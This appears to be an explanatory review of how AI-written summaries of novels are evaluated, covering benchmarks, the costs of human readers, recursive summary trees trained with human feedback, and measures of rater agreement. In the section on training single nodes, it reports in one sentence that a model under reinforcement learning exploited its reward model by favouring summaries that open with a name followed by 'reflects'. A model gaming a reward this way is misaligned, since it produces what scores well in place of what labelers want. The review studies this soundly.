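Some of the models' errors are disagreements about how much a reader may infer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that describes a ghost in Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* as benevolent, because the novel never states outright that she is entirely benevolent. The human label was "true" because she keeps helping the heroine. Under NoCha's instructions, models had to reject a statement if any part of it was false, which may encourage such strict readings. The second readers' high agreement suggests that people seldom disagree about these cases.

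### Questions that a model writes

The cost of paying readers limits how many questions researchers can collect. For *NovelHopQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 4,000 questions about 83 Project Gutenberg novels. The process starts with an important word that occurs at least 50 times in a novel, such as a character's name. A program picks a paragraph containing that word, and GPT-4o writes a question and answer from it. GPT-4o then picks a related word from the paragraph, the program finds another paragraph containing both words, and GPT-4o rewrites the question so that answering it requires both paragraphs. Repeating this gives questions that draw on up to four paragraphs.

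Two paragraphs that share a name and another word may have little to do with each other in the plot, so a question based on them may be a list of loosely connected details. One question that Gupta and colleagues give as an example mentions a swelling river, silent frogs, sputtering lanterns and spinning compasses, then asks which four omens the villagers saw, and the answer is the same four things. Most of the questions must be harder than this, because no model answered more than 7% of a sample correctly without the text.

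The checks on *NovelHopQA* compared the questions with their source paragraphs. Ten undergraduates rated a sample of the questions. Their average scores for how well a question fitted its paragraphs were above 6.5 out of 7, and they judged that about 95% needed the intended number of steps. They did not have to read the novels, so they could miss a later chapter that changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues also gave seven models only the source paragraphs and report that they discarded every question that any model failed. But the weakest model failed about 91 of the 1,000 single-paragraph questions, and Gupta and colleagues removed only 37, so either the rule or one of the figures must be wrong.

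Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the results could reflect the blind spots of GPT-4o, which wrote the questions, and GPT-4.1, which marked the answers. The tested models read excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could handle a complete novel.

*SagaScale* combines both kinds of source. Du and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write questions from a section of a novel's encyclopedia article and related passages from the novel. The article supplied an overview of the plot, and the passages supplied exact details. The models under test receive only the novel, so, as in NarrativeQA, they lack the overview used to write the questions. Here, though, the passages can also reveal errors in the article.

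A second model then searched the web and kept only the questions whose answers it could confirm. Du and colleagues also dropped questions whose keywords returned very few Google results compared with others about the same novel, reasoning that people rarely ask such things. These two filters favor facts that people discuss online, whereas the closed-book filter tends to remove such facts. The remaining questions cover a narrow selection of what happens in a novel, limited to facts that a search engine can find but the four models used for closed-book filtering did not recall.

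The researchers checked 100 of the remaining questions by hand and found that all were answerable from the novel and 95 were fully correct. If that sample is typical, a model that understood every novel perfectly could lose up to about 5 points because of errors in the questions or the answer key.

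## Getting judgments from people who have read the book

NoCha relied on people who had already read the novels. Experimenters can also pay people to read the books, ask authors to judge summaries of their own unpublished work, or use published study guides.

### Paying people to read

Experimenters who pay people to read can choose the books and hire as many readers for each as they can afford. Wu and colleagues paid their labelers by the hour. Two labelers read each of 40 books, and on average each took over 12 hours to read a book and over one hour to summarize it. This added up to more than 1,040 hours of work before anyone rated a model's summary.

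Tasks within the summary tree are much shorter. At a leaf, a labeler spent about 2.5 minutes reading the passage, then either 4 minutes writing a summary or 1.5 minutes comparing two. Across the whole tree, a written summary or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated that reading and summarizing a book takes over 50 times as long as one decomposed task. At 13 hours, a book takes 52 times as long as a 15-minute task and 120 times as long as a 6.5-minute leaf summary. Labelers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books in the time needed for 100,000 written summaries and comparisons within trees.

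This saving is per judgment. The average book in the experiment had about 200 leaves, so one comparison at every leaf, at 4 minutes each, would take 800 minutes, slightly longer than reading and summarizing the book. Decomposition saves human time only because the labelers judge a sample of the nodes.

The main risk with paid readers is that they skim. Hourly pay gives them less reason to hurry than a flat fee would. Wu and colleagues also had each labeler write a summary of the book before rating any others, which is hard to do well without having read it. But a labeler who has just decided what belongs in a summary may mark down a good one that makes different choices.

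### People who have already read the book

For FABLES, Kim and colleagues used Upwork to recruit 14 native English speakers who reported having read at least one recent book. They bought electronic copies of 26 books that these people listed. Readers received $200 per book for judging five summaries, which took about 11 hours on average, with a standard deviation of more than 6 hours. An appendix instead gives the pay as $200 to $250 and the time as around 10 hours.

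The work took this long because the readers checked every statement in each summary and gave reasons and quotations. They checked about 121 statements per book, so each statement took between five and six minutes. Hiring these readers still cost less than hiring people who would first have had to spend 12 hours reading the book.

With this method, the readers strongly influence which books the experimenters can use. Twelve of the 26 books in FABLES are at least partly romances. Kim and colleagues wanted books from 2023 or 2024, but their list dates *Sorrow and Bliss* to 2020 and *Flawless* to 2022, which makes it more likely that the models were trained on these two.

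Finding two people who have read the same recent novel is also difficult. Kim and colleagues hired a second reader for only two of their books and considered it unfeasible for all of them. A second opinion on part of the material costs less. Karpinska and colleagues paid their second readers $285 in total, or about $48 per book for six books.

Another weakness is that readers forget details. Someone who finished a novel months ago may remember who the murderer was but not which of two sisters found the letter. Experimenters also have to take the readers' word that they read the book.

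### Authors and study guides

An author knows a story better than any hired reader. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to judge summaries of their own unpublished short stories. They found the writers through mailing lists for creative-writing programs, posts on X and direct emails, and checked their education or portfolios. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published before.

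The writers received $50 per story for both its use and the evaluation. They rated three summaries of a story in about 5 to 10 minutes. The researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to do the same, because they had to read the story first.

Writers who share unpublished work take a risk, so the researchers said in the consent form that they would store the stories on password-protected university computers, delete them after the study and ask before printing any excerpt. But the stories had to pass through the systems of three AI companies, which said they would not train on the text, though they might keep it for 30 to 90 days.

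An author may judge a summary by what they meant to convey, even if the story does not convey it. In *Reading Subtext*, the top rating for interpretation went to summaries that touched on themes the writer had "hoped to communicate". A second reader could help to separate what the story conveys from what the author intended, but would lack the author's knowledge.

Unpublished work is also scarce. Subbiah and colleagues accepted at most five stories from each writer so that no one would dominate, but four writers still supplied 20 of the 25. No story was longer than 9,900 tokens. The same arrangement could work with a novel, and its author would not need 12 hours to read it, but few authors have several finished, unpublished novels.

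Study guides such as SparkNotes and CliffsNotes already exist and are free to consult. Their writers know nothing about the experiment, so they cannot favor one model. But Wu and colleagues note that collections of these guides typically cover only hundreds of well-known titles, and cite one with 439 pairs of books and summaries. Models are likely to know both the books and the guides, as GPT-4 did with some of those in BookSum. Someone also still has to compare the guide with the model's summary, and the guide is no help in settling a dispute about an event it leaves out.

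| Source of judgment | Published cost | Time before and during judging | Getting a second opinion | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People paid to read | Hourly wage | Over 12 hours to read, plus judging | Hire another reader | Expense, skimming |
| People who have already read the book | $200 for five summaries | About 11 hours of detailed checking | Hard for recent books | Faded memory, false reports of having read it, narrow choice of books |
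| Authors of unpublished stories | $50 per story | 5–10 minutes to rate three summaries | Needs a new reader | Judging by intention, small supply |
| Study guides | Free to consult | None for reading, but someone must make the comparison | Other guides, for famous books | Models know the guides, gaps in coverage |

The times in the table are for different tasks. The authors gave overall ratings of short-story summaries, while the people in FABLES checked individual statements about novels. Some judgments need no knowledge of the book. For *BooookScore*, Chang and colleagues paid people who had not read the books $15 per summary just to mark passages they found confusing, which took about 30 minutes.

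### A budget for thirty books

The costs below are calculated from published figures and are not the budget of an actual project. They assume 30 books, with two readers and five summaries per book, judged in as much detail as in FABLES. The hourly rate of $18.18 also comes from FABLES ($200 ÷ 11 hours). Reading a book is assumed to take 12 hours, the average for Wu and colleagues' labelers.

| Step | Already read the book | Paid to read it |
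|---|---|---|
| Readings needed | 30 × 2 = 60 | 30 × 2 = 60 |
| Paid hours per reader and book | 11 | 12 + 11 = 23 |
| Total hours | 60 × 11 = 660 | 60 × 23 = 1,380 |
| Total pay at $18.18 an hour | $12,000 | $25,091 |
| Judgments of whole summaries | 60 × 5 = 300 | 60 × 5 = 300 |
| Pay per judgment | $40 | $84 |

Paying for the reading roughly doubles the cost. At $30 an hour, the highest rate NoCha's annotators earned, the total would be $19,800 without paid reading and $41,400 with it. These totals exclude recruitment, Upwork's fees, the researchers' time and the books. Assuming an electronic copy costs $15, buying one for each of the 60 readings would add $900.

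Recruiting people who already know the book saves proportionally more when the judging is quicker. Suppose that readers only give each summary an overall rating and that this takes half an hour. People who know the book would then work 60 × 2.5 = 150 hours for $2,727, while people paid to read it would work 60 × 14.5 = 870 hours for $15,818.

The cheaper column assumes that two suitable people exist for every book, which FABLES gives reason to doubt. A compromise is to recruit, for each book, one person who has already read it and pay a second to read it. For 30 books at the FABLES rate, this costs 30 × ($200 + $418), or about $18,500. The second reader will have read the book recently and did not choose it, which gives some protection against the first reader's faded memory or fondness for the genre.

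Even $12,000 is more than many researchers want to spend, and several recent projects have had people read less instead. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), which studies summary trees that draw on the source text when merging summaries, used human judges for only one book. The paper describes hiring several people to read and understand books as prohibitively expensive, and notes that the 10 hours reported for FABLES do not include the reading. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) relies on an automated evaluation of book-length comprehension. Three postgraduate students checked the evaluation's main components for $30 an hour plus bonuses.

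For *LongNovel* (2026), a test of whether models can detect false statements in summaries, 16 people worked on 29 Chinese novels. They divided each book into units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. One person summarized a unit and two others revised the summary, so nobody had to read a whole novel. The researchers then joined the unit summaries and used them to check a model's shorter summary of a longer stretch of text. They do not give a cost per book.

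Sharing out the reading this way is practical, but the result would be poor ground truth for testing a summary tree. The human reference is itself produced by decomposition, so it may leave out the same early clues as the model's summary, and comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

### Running the task

Experimenters usually need the text in electronic form as well as a copy for the reader. Wu and colleagues reimbursed their labelers for the books. Kim and colleagues bought e-books from Amazon and converted them to plain text, which they used to generate the summaries and to show the book to the readers.

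The FABLES interface shows the statements to check on the left of the screen and the full book on the right. Readers can scroll through the book or search it by keyword. Clicking a statement opens a window where they enter a verdict, a reason and a quotation. The instructions said that readers should have read the whole book closely beforehand and should not need to reread it to judge most statements.

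The search function helps a reader who remembers a scene but not its details. It is less useful for checking claims about events that never happen. To reject a claim that two characters quarrel, the reader has to know that they never quarrel in the book, and a search for "quarrel" won't show that.

Kim and colleagues estimated that an annotation took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, so they let readers save their work at any point. If that is the time for one summary, five take 7.5 to 12.5 hours, which fits the reported average of 11. Readers saw the five summaries in random order, so tiredness and growing familiarity with the task would not always affect their judgments of the same model.

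Checking that someone has read the book is harder than any of this. Time records can reveal impossible speeds. Finishing a 100,000-word novel in 12 hours means reading about 140 words a minute, while finishing it in 3 hours would mean reading more than 550. But people can read quickly and still be careful. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) logged how long seven people took to read and rate pairs of 450-word stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers attributed one person's high speed to work as a professional reader, and noted that this person kept a steady pace throughout. Leaving out this person's ratings changed the results about as much as leaving out those of much slower participants.

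Time records also don't help when people read the book before the project began. Experimenters could add questions with known answers, as *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* did for crowd workers who judged summaries. The questions made up 5–10% of each task, and the researchers rejected the work of anyone who failed them. For a novel, such questions should concern events that reviews do not mention. Someone with the electronic text could still cheat by searching it or giving it to an AI model. A short conversation about the book before hiring would be harder to fake, though it would take up the researchers' time.

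### Spreading the reading over many judgments

Once someone has read a book, each further judgment is relatively cheap. If reading takes 12 hours and checking each summary takes 2.2 hours (11 ÷ 5), a reader who judges n summaries spends an average of 2.2 + 12/n hours on each. At $18.18 an hour, the average cost per judgment is $258 for one summary, $84 for five and $55 for fifteen. It never falls below $40, the cost of checking one summary.

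Wu and colleagues did this at both the top and the bottom of the tree. Their largest models alone supplied 15 summaries of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* for rating. At the leaves, labelers usually made three comparisons among three summaries of the same passage, which cut the reading time per comparison from 2.5 minutes to about 0.8. The researchers expected each comparison to take 2.3 minutes in total but measured 1.8. They suggest that labelers saved time on reading the summaries, and that the three comparisons overlap. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Three unrelated comparisons have eight possible outcomes, but three summaries can be ranked in only six ways, so the set carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information instead of 3.

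The approach worked less well for writing. Wu and colleagues briefly tried having labelers write several summaries of the same passage, but stopped because the summaries were too similar. They also struggled to get one person to write several distinct summaries of a whole book.

Ratings that share a reader and a book have a similar problem, because a reader who misunderstood the ending may repeat that mistake in all of them. Let r be the correlation between one reader's ratings of different summaries of the same book by the same model. Then n such ratings are about as useful as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones for estimating the model's average quality across books. With an invented r of 0.5, five ratings are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and fifteen to 1.9. The loss is smaller when the aim is to compare two models on the same book, because a reader's harshness lowers both models'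 ratings.

A reader may also start to confuse the book with the summaries, some of which contain false events. Kim and colleagues checked for inconsistency by comparing the first and last summaries that readers judged for five books. Forty-six statements in the first summaries had an equivalent in the last, and the readers gave the same verdict both times in every case. This is some evidence that long sessions did not make the verdicts arbitrary, but a reader who misremembers an event would probably judge it wrongly both times. Only another reader or a careful search of the text would reveal the mistake.

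## Building the summary tree step by step

In both Wu and colleagues' study and FABLES, readers judged summaries that came from summary trees. Wu and colleagues described how they built theirs in enough detail for someone else to do the same.

### From passages to the root

A program first removes material such as publishing details, then cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter boundaries or blank lines where possible. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 consecutive passage summaries, and the model summarizes these in at most 192 tokens. At every level above that, the program joins up to 8 summaries and the limit is 384 tokens. If a summary exceeds its limit, the program cuts off the end.

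An average book had about 200 leaves and 20 nodes at height 1. The other counts in the table follow from the group sizes. The last column shows how many tokens are left in GPT-3's 2,048-token input when every summary reaches its length limit.

| Height | Input to each node | Summary limit (tokens) | Nodes in an average book | Space left (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 | About 200 | About 1,320 |
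| 1 | 10–13 leaf summaries | 192 | About 20 | 192–576 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 | 3 | 128 or more |
| 3 (root) | 3 summaries from height 2 | 384 | 1 | 512 or more |

These group sizes also explain why most trees reached height 3. A tree of height 2 can cover at most 8 × 13 × 600 = 62,400 tokens, about half of an average book. A third level raises the maximum to about 500,000 tokens, so only very long books needed a fourth.

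The following loop builds such a tree from the bottom up:

```
pieces = split(book, about 600 tokens each)
height = 0
repeat:
    limit = 128 if height is 0, 192 if height is 1, otherwise 384
    summaries = empty list
    for each piece, in order:
        context = the most recent summaries in the list that fit
        add model(context, piece, limit) to summaries
    if there is only one summary: return it
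    height = height + 1
    size = 10 to 13 if height is 1, otherwise up to 8
    pieces = join(summaries, in groups of this size)
```

Wu and colleagues' pseudocode works from the top down. It divides the book into large parts, divides those again until they are short enough to summarize, and combines the summaries on the way back up. Building the tree from the bottom up also works, because a node needs only its own input and the earlier summaries at its level.

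The splitting program also shifts the cuts slightly at random. Wu and colleagues used this to get several summaries of a book from the same model, and the summaries differed considerably even when the model always chose the most likely next token. If an experimenter compares two methods using one tree each, part of the difference may therefore come from where the cuts fell.

### Previous context

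A passage from the middle of a novel may refer to a character only as "she". To help the model identify her, each task includes earlier summaries from the same depth, which Wu and colleagues call the previous context. When the model summarizes pages 5 and 6, for example, it also receives the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The input consists of these summaries, a separator, the text to summarize and the phrase "TL;DR:". If the input is too long, the program drops the oldest part of the previous context.

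The earlier summaries also show the model where to continue from. The program later joins the summaries, so each new one should follow smoothly from the last. When labelers wrote summaries, they saw the same context and marked guesses with notes such as "[maybe]".

At a leaf, about ten earlier summaries of the maximum length fit in the context, covering roughly 6,000 tokens of text, or 5% of an average book. With shorter summaries, the context reaches further back, but it will still usually omit someone who last appeared a hundred pages ago. At height 1, only one to three full-length summaries fit, although each covers as much text as 10 to 13 leaves.

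Wu and colleagues also tried including the book's preceding text, but this worked less well because too little of it fit in the context window. Many current models can fit both the preceding text and the summaries, so this choice is worth testing again.

### Training on single nodes

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and used one model for every height of the tree, after finding that separate models for leaves and height 1 worked less well. They first trained the model by behavioral cloning, which means training it to imitate human examples. A labeler read the input to one node and wrote a summary, and the model learned to assign a higher probability to each token in that summary.

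Next, the model wrote two summaries for the same node, and a labeler chose the better one based on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, labelers also considered whether a summary described larger developments and themes or merely listed events. Labelers took length into account, since a longer summary might otherwise win just because it contained more.

A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each summary a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a labeler is to prefer summary A to summary B:

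P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%, and with a lead of two points it is 88%.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the summarizing model writes summaries and training makes those with high scores more likely. The reward model only approximates what labelers want, so the summarizer may find odd text that scores well. To limit this, the training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model it started with:

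adjusted reward = r − β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the current model assigns to the summary, p₀ is the starting model's probability, and β was usually 0.02. A summary that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.09 points. Despite the penalty, the model at one stage strongly favored summaries that began with a name followed by "reflects". Wu and colleagues therefore started each new round of reinforcement learning from the latest model trained on human examples rather than from the previous round's result.

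Comparisons became more useful once the model had trained on enough examples. In a test on leaves with a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 human summaries combined with 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 human summaries. But 10,000 of each produced a clearly better model than 20,000 human summaries. Comparisons also took labelers less time.

All of this feedback applies to one node at a time. The quality of the final book summary does not affect the reward for the nodes below it.

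### The order of training

Nodes above the leaves take summaries as input, so training on them before the model can write reasonable leaf summaries would waste labelers' time. Wu and colleagues started by training on the "first leaves", the 10 to 13 leaves under the first node at height 1. They then added that node to form the "first subtree", and finally trained on the full tree. They had no formal rule for when to move on and did so when the model seemed good enough.

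Training in this order reduces what Wu and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift, which arises because the tree feeds the model's own summaries back to it. Suppose version A of the model writes the leaf summaries, and version B learns to merge them. When B summarizes a whole book, it has to merge its own leaf summaries, which may be shorter than A's or leave out different things. The researchers can train a version C on B's summaries, but C will then write its own leaf summaries, and the shift returns. It is more severe near the root, where the input depends on more of the model's earlier output.

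They did not measure how much harm the shift did. Further training on leaves generally led to better summaries at height 1, so the benefit of better input seems to have outweighed the mismatch. Reinforcement learning also gave the model some practice on its own output, because in each full-tree exercise it summarized a group of neighboring nodes and then merged those summaries. But if the nodes were above the leaves, their input still came from trees that an earlier model had generated.

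For full-tree training, Wu and colleagues chose a depth at random and then a node at that depth. Only about a third of the training tasks were therefore leaves, although leaves make up almost nine in ten nodes in an average tree. They suggest this as one reason why full-tree training disappointed them. Another is that labelers agreed less often when the input summaries were incoherent, which made the training signal noisier. Their last full-tree model did worse at every height, which weakens the sampling explanation, because too little training on leaves should have hurt performance on leaves most.

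More recent projects often skip the training and give a model written instructions instead, as Chang and colleagues did for *BooookScore*. Prompting makes a tree much cheaper to build. The resulting tree can show how decomposition affects a summary, but not whether people's judgments of single nodes are good enough to train a model, which the original experiment also tested.

### Where to cut the book

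When a program splits the book, every task in the tree can have the same format, which helps when labelers have to judge thousands of them. But the splits don't depend on the book's content, so they may separate a question from its answer.

In hindsight, they wished their passages had been even shorter than 600 tokens. The reward model did not work as well on leaves as it had on Reddit posts in earlier work, and they thought shorter texts might have given encouraging results sooner. Halving the passages would double the number of leaves and give each one less of the surrounding scene.

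Many later systems follow the structure of the book. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) splits a book at its chapter headings, or into passages of about 4,000 words if it has none. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a procedure with separate levels for scenes, chapters and the whole book. It produces bullet points at each level because its designers believe that prose summaries lose more detail. *Attention Flows* (2026) instead treats the whole book as one passage, so the tree has only one node. It had nine models summarize 150 novels, the longest of which had 488,101 tokens, and used only models that could take more than 500,000 tokens at once.

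A model can also choose where to divide the text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a model to divide 925 short stories from Reddit into coherent parts, then divide each part again, sometimes down to single tokens. The aim was to study the structure of language, but a summary tree could use the upper levels of such a division.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model control the entire procedure. They store the text in a programming environment, and the main model initially receives only the text's length, its opening words and instructions for reading more. The model then writes code to search the text, split it and send the pieces to other model calls. The program saves the answers, and the main model can write more code to combine them. It can split a book by chapter to answer one question and search for a character's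 name to answer another.

None of the tasks they tested involved novels. The task closest to a novel in length had about 131,000 tokens and required a model to sort nearly all of a long list of questions into types and combine the results. GPT-5 scored 44 when it read the list directly, 36 with the programming environment but no calls to other models, and 56 with both. The benefit of these calls depends on the task and the model. On questions about computer code, Qwen3-Coder scored 66 without them and 56 with them.

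This flexibility makes the steps harder to supervise in a test on books. Labelers would have to judge whether the model chose the right pieces and summarized them correctly. Two runs on one novel might also divide it in unrelated ways, so researchers could not compare the two trees node by node.

### Merging summaries or updating one

Chang and colleagues compared two ways of combining passages. One, hierarchical merging, uses a tree like the one above, except that each merge takes as many consecutive summaries as the model's input allows. If a result is too long, the program prompts the model to write it again.

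Incremental updating keeps a single running summary. The model summarizes the first passage, then receives the current summary with each later passage and revises it. The model tends to add material and rarely removes any, so Chang and colleagues needed a separate instruction to compress the summary whenever it became too long.

With updating, the model always has some account of everything that came before, which should help with flashbacks and changes of viewpoint. But at each step it has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary. Merging is a simpler operation, though a model summarizing one passage may lack information it needs from another.

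The size of the passages affects updating much more than merging. An average book in Chang and colleagues' set, at 190,000 tokens, requires 92 updates after the first summary with passages of 2,048 tokens, but only two with passages of 88,000. They measured coherence as the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found nothing confusing.

| Claude 2's passage size | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|
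| 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

The low score for short passages suggests that repeated revision caused much of the trouble. These scores measure only how clearly a summary reads, so a summary can score well and still be false or omit the main plot. Four people compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries and found the updated summary more detailed in 83 pairs, but they preferred the merged one overall in 54.

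Some researchers still choose updating. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) updates its summary one chapter at a time and tracks both the plot and the characters. For studying oversight, however, a tree makes mistakes easier to trace. In a tree of height 3, someone can follow a false statement from the root to the original text in four steps, whereas in a running summary the mistake may have entered at any of 92 updates.

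### One tree or a new one for each question

A general summary tree can be used to answer any number of questions, but only if its summaries contain the answers. Wu and colleagues also tried adding a question to the instructions at every node. The model had to answer the question from the input or, if it could not, summarize whatever was relevant. A detail that would seem minor in a general summary can then reach the root if it is relevant to the question.

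Question-specific trees require many model calls because each question needs a new tree. At about 224 nodes per book, 30 questions would take 6,720 calls. A general tree would take 224 calls to build the summaries and 30 more to answer the questions. In a small trial, the question-specific trees gave better answers.

Other systems try to avoid processing the whole book for each question. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* describes an agent that first reads a short description of each chapter, with the names the chapter introduces, and then opens the chapters it needs. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), which deals with summaries of one aspect of a story, compares both of Chang and colleagues' procedures with retrieval, in which a search program selects passages that match the requested aspect. Either shortcut may miss a relevant passage whose importance isn't obvious.

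A member of the OpenAI team proposed that a node could also send a question about an earlier chapter to another copy of the model. The general form of Wu and colleagues' algorithm allows this because it requests one subtask at a time, so a later request can depend on an earlier answer. In their book experiment, the program used this feature only to move on to the next passage.

They also considered letting labelers consult the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could take only short inputs and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' work. Models now accept longer inputs, so the first reason matters much less. But a model that can ask questions still has to detect when it needs to ask one, and a summary may look complete even when it misidentifies a character.

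### Adding source text or more models

Another remedy is to include some of the original text in every merge, whether or not the model requests it. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata select passages in three ways. They use a model trained to pick important sentences, search for passages that resemble the summary, or have the summarizer cite passages as it writes and keep the ones cited most often. The selected passages then either replace the summaries at the next merge or accompany them as support.

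The tests of these methods used novels averaging about 133,000 tokens, split into passages of 8,000 tokens, which gives about 17 leaves per book. Support generally worked better than replacement when the results were compared with professionally written plot summaries. Source passages spend many words on one event, so a merge that uses only those passages may miss the wider story.

Source text can correct a summary only if the relevant passage is still available. In this design, each level selects from the passages that the level below kept, so if the program drops an early clue at the first level, no later merge can recover it. Labelers who judged such a merge would also have to read about twice as much, because the selected passages are about as long as the summaries.

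*NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) divides the work among three agents, each a model with its own instructions. The first rewrites dialogue as third-person prose, the second summarizes the rewritten text in groups of eight scenes, and the third shortens the result. The third agent compresses a few sentences at a time, joins the outputs, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. If a round makes the summary shorter than the target length, the program uses the previous version.

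This gives good control over length. But unless the summary is short enough to fit into one group, no agent reads all of it at once, so no step connects the whole story as a root node would. The rewriting can also introduce mistakes. If the first agent attributes a confession to the wrong character, a labeler who checks the summary against the rewritten scene will not notice. On film scripts, the rewriting raised the similarity to reference summaries from 63.9 to 65.7 on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning as well as wording.

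In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide the work by role instead of dividing the book. Some agents write a summary from the document while others write a quiz of 30 questions about it. Reviewers look for faults in both, accept any that at least two of them report, and debate the rest before voting. Another agent, the examinee, takes the quiz using only the summary. The writers receive its results and the reviewers' criticisms, and the process repeats until the agents find no problems or reach the limit on rounds.

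The quiz gives the writers feedback on the whole summary, which Wu and colleagues' nodes never received. But Wang and colleagues' agents need access to the full document, so their system does not show whether supervision can work when each judge sees only a small part of it. Scoring the finished summary with questions also requires a separate set, because the writers have already revised the summary to answer the quiz questions.

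## Rating whole summaries and measuring whether raters agree

The most direct way to score a book summary is to ask people who have read the book. Wu and colleagues did this for 40 books from 2020. Two labelers read each book and rated the overall quality of the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

They also rated four criteria on the same scale. Accuracy, their word for faithfulness, means everything in the summary agrees with the book. Coverage means the summary contains the important information and little else. Coherence means it makes sense without the book, and abstraction means it describes larger developments and themes where possible instead of listing events.

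The table gives average ratings for summaries of three of the books. Each human summary is the better of the two written for its book, and each model summary comes from a 175-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate overall scores of 2, 5 and 6, so the table doesn't show how often the model received those scores.

| Book | Written by | Overall | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Abstraction |
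|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | Person | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| *In an Instant* | Model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| *Big Summer* | Person | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| *Big Summer* | Model | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| *Dear Edward* | Person | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| *Dear Edward* | Model | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

*In an Instant* is about Finn, who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In the model's summary, her friend Mo dies in the crash instead, but later appears at a wedding. The labelers rated this summary higher for abstraction than the human-written one, so a good abstraction score is not evidence that a summary is accurate.

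A summary's rating on one criterion may also influence its ratings on others. A weaker model's summary of *Dear Edward* states that Edward is the only survivor of a plane crash, then repeatedly states that he is famous for surviving. The statement about the crash is true, but the summary's accuracy score averaged only 2.5. Its overall score was 1.0, and the labelers' general dislike of it may have lowered its other ratings.

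According to OpenAI, the average human summary scored about 6, and just over 5% of the best model's summaries reached that rating. To calculate the uncertainty, Wu and colleagues averaged the ratings for each book and then compared the 40 averages, so several summaries of one book did not count as independent evidence.

These results come from models built on GPT-3, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Later evaluations by readers used other texts and scales, so they can't show how far the scores have risen. In Subbiah and colleagues' study of unpublished short stories, nine writers found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 produced excellent summaries about half the time, but they also found mistakes about the story in more than half of each model's summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which did not test whole novels, crowd workers found newer models' summaries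 polished but less informative than human ones.

Subbiah and colleagues' results also show how coarse an overall rating can be. Their writers rated faithfulness from 1 to 4, where 4 meant that everything in the summary was correct. Seven of them then highlighted individual errors and marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries they had just given a 4.

### Judging a summary for its length

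Length had considerably affected quality ratings in earlier work on Reddit posts, so Wu and colleagues told labelers to treat a summary's length as its budget. Between a 100-token summary and a 200-token one, labelers were to prefer whichever made better use of its own budget. They report that length then had an insignificant effect on the ratings.

This instruction discourages a model from filling all the available space, but it changes what the score measures. A 100-token summary that explains only the central conflict could score higher than a 380-token summary that also covers two subplots but is less well written. A reader who wants to know what happens in the book might still prefer the longer one. Labelers also have to imagine how good a summary of each length could be, and their standards may differ.

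Asking every model for the same length would make the comparison simpler, but models don't always comply. Subbiah and colleagues asked for about 400 words and received an average of 373 from Claude and 502 from GPT-4. Experimenters can report the lengths beside the ratings, or estimate the effect of length on the ratings and subtract it. Subtracting it can also remove a real advantage if the better model writes longer summaries.

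### What 80% agreement means

Wu and colleagues report that labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better. This is percent agreement, the number of pairs on which both people made the same choice divided by the total number of pairs. Two people who chose at random would also agree on about half the pairs. A chance-corrected coefficient such as Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

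κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 80% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. The labelers achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The 50% figure is an assumption, because Wu and colleagues report only the percentage of agreement and do not say how they counted ties. Suppose each labeler prefers the first summary 40% of the time, the second 40% and calls a tie the remaining 20%. Chance agreement is then 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.69. If Wu and colleagues instead dropped every pair that either labeler rated as a tie, they removed many of the closest decisions, which would raise the percentage.

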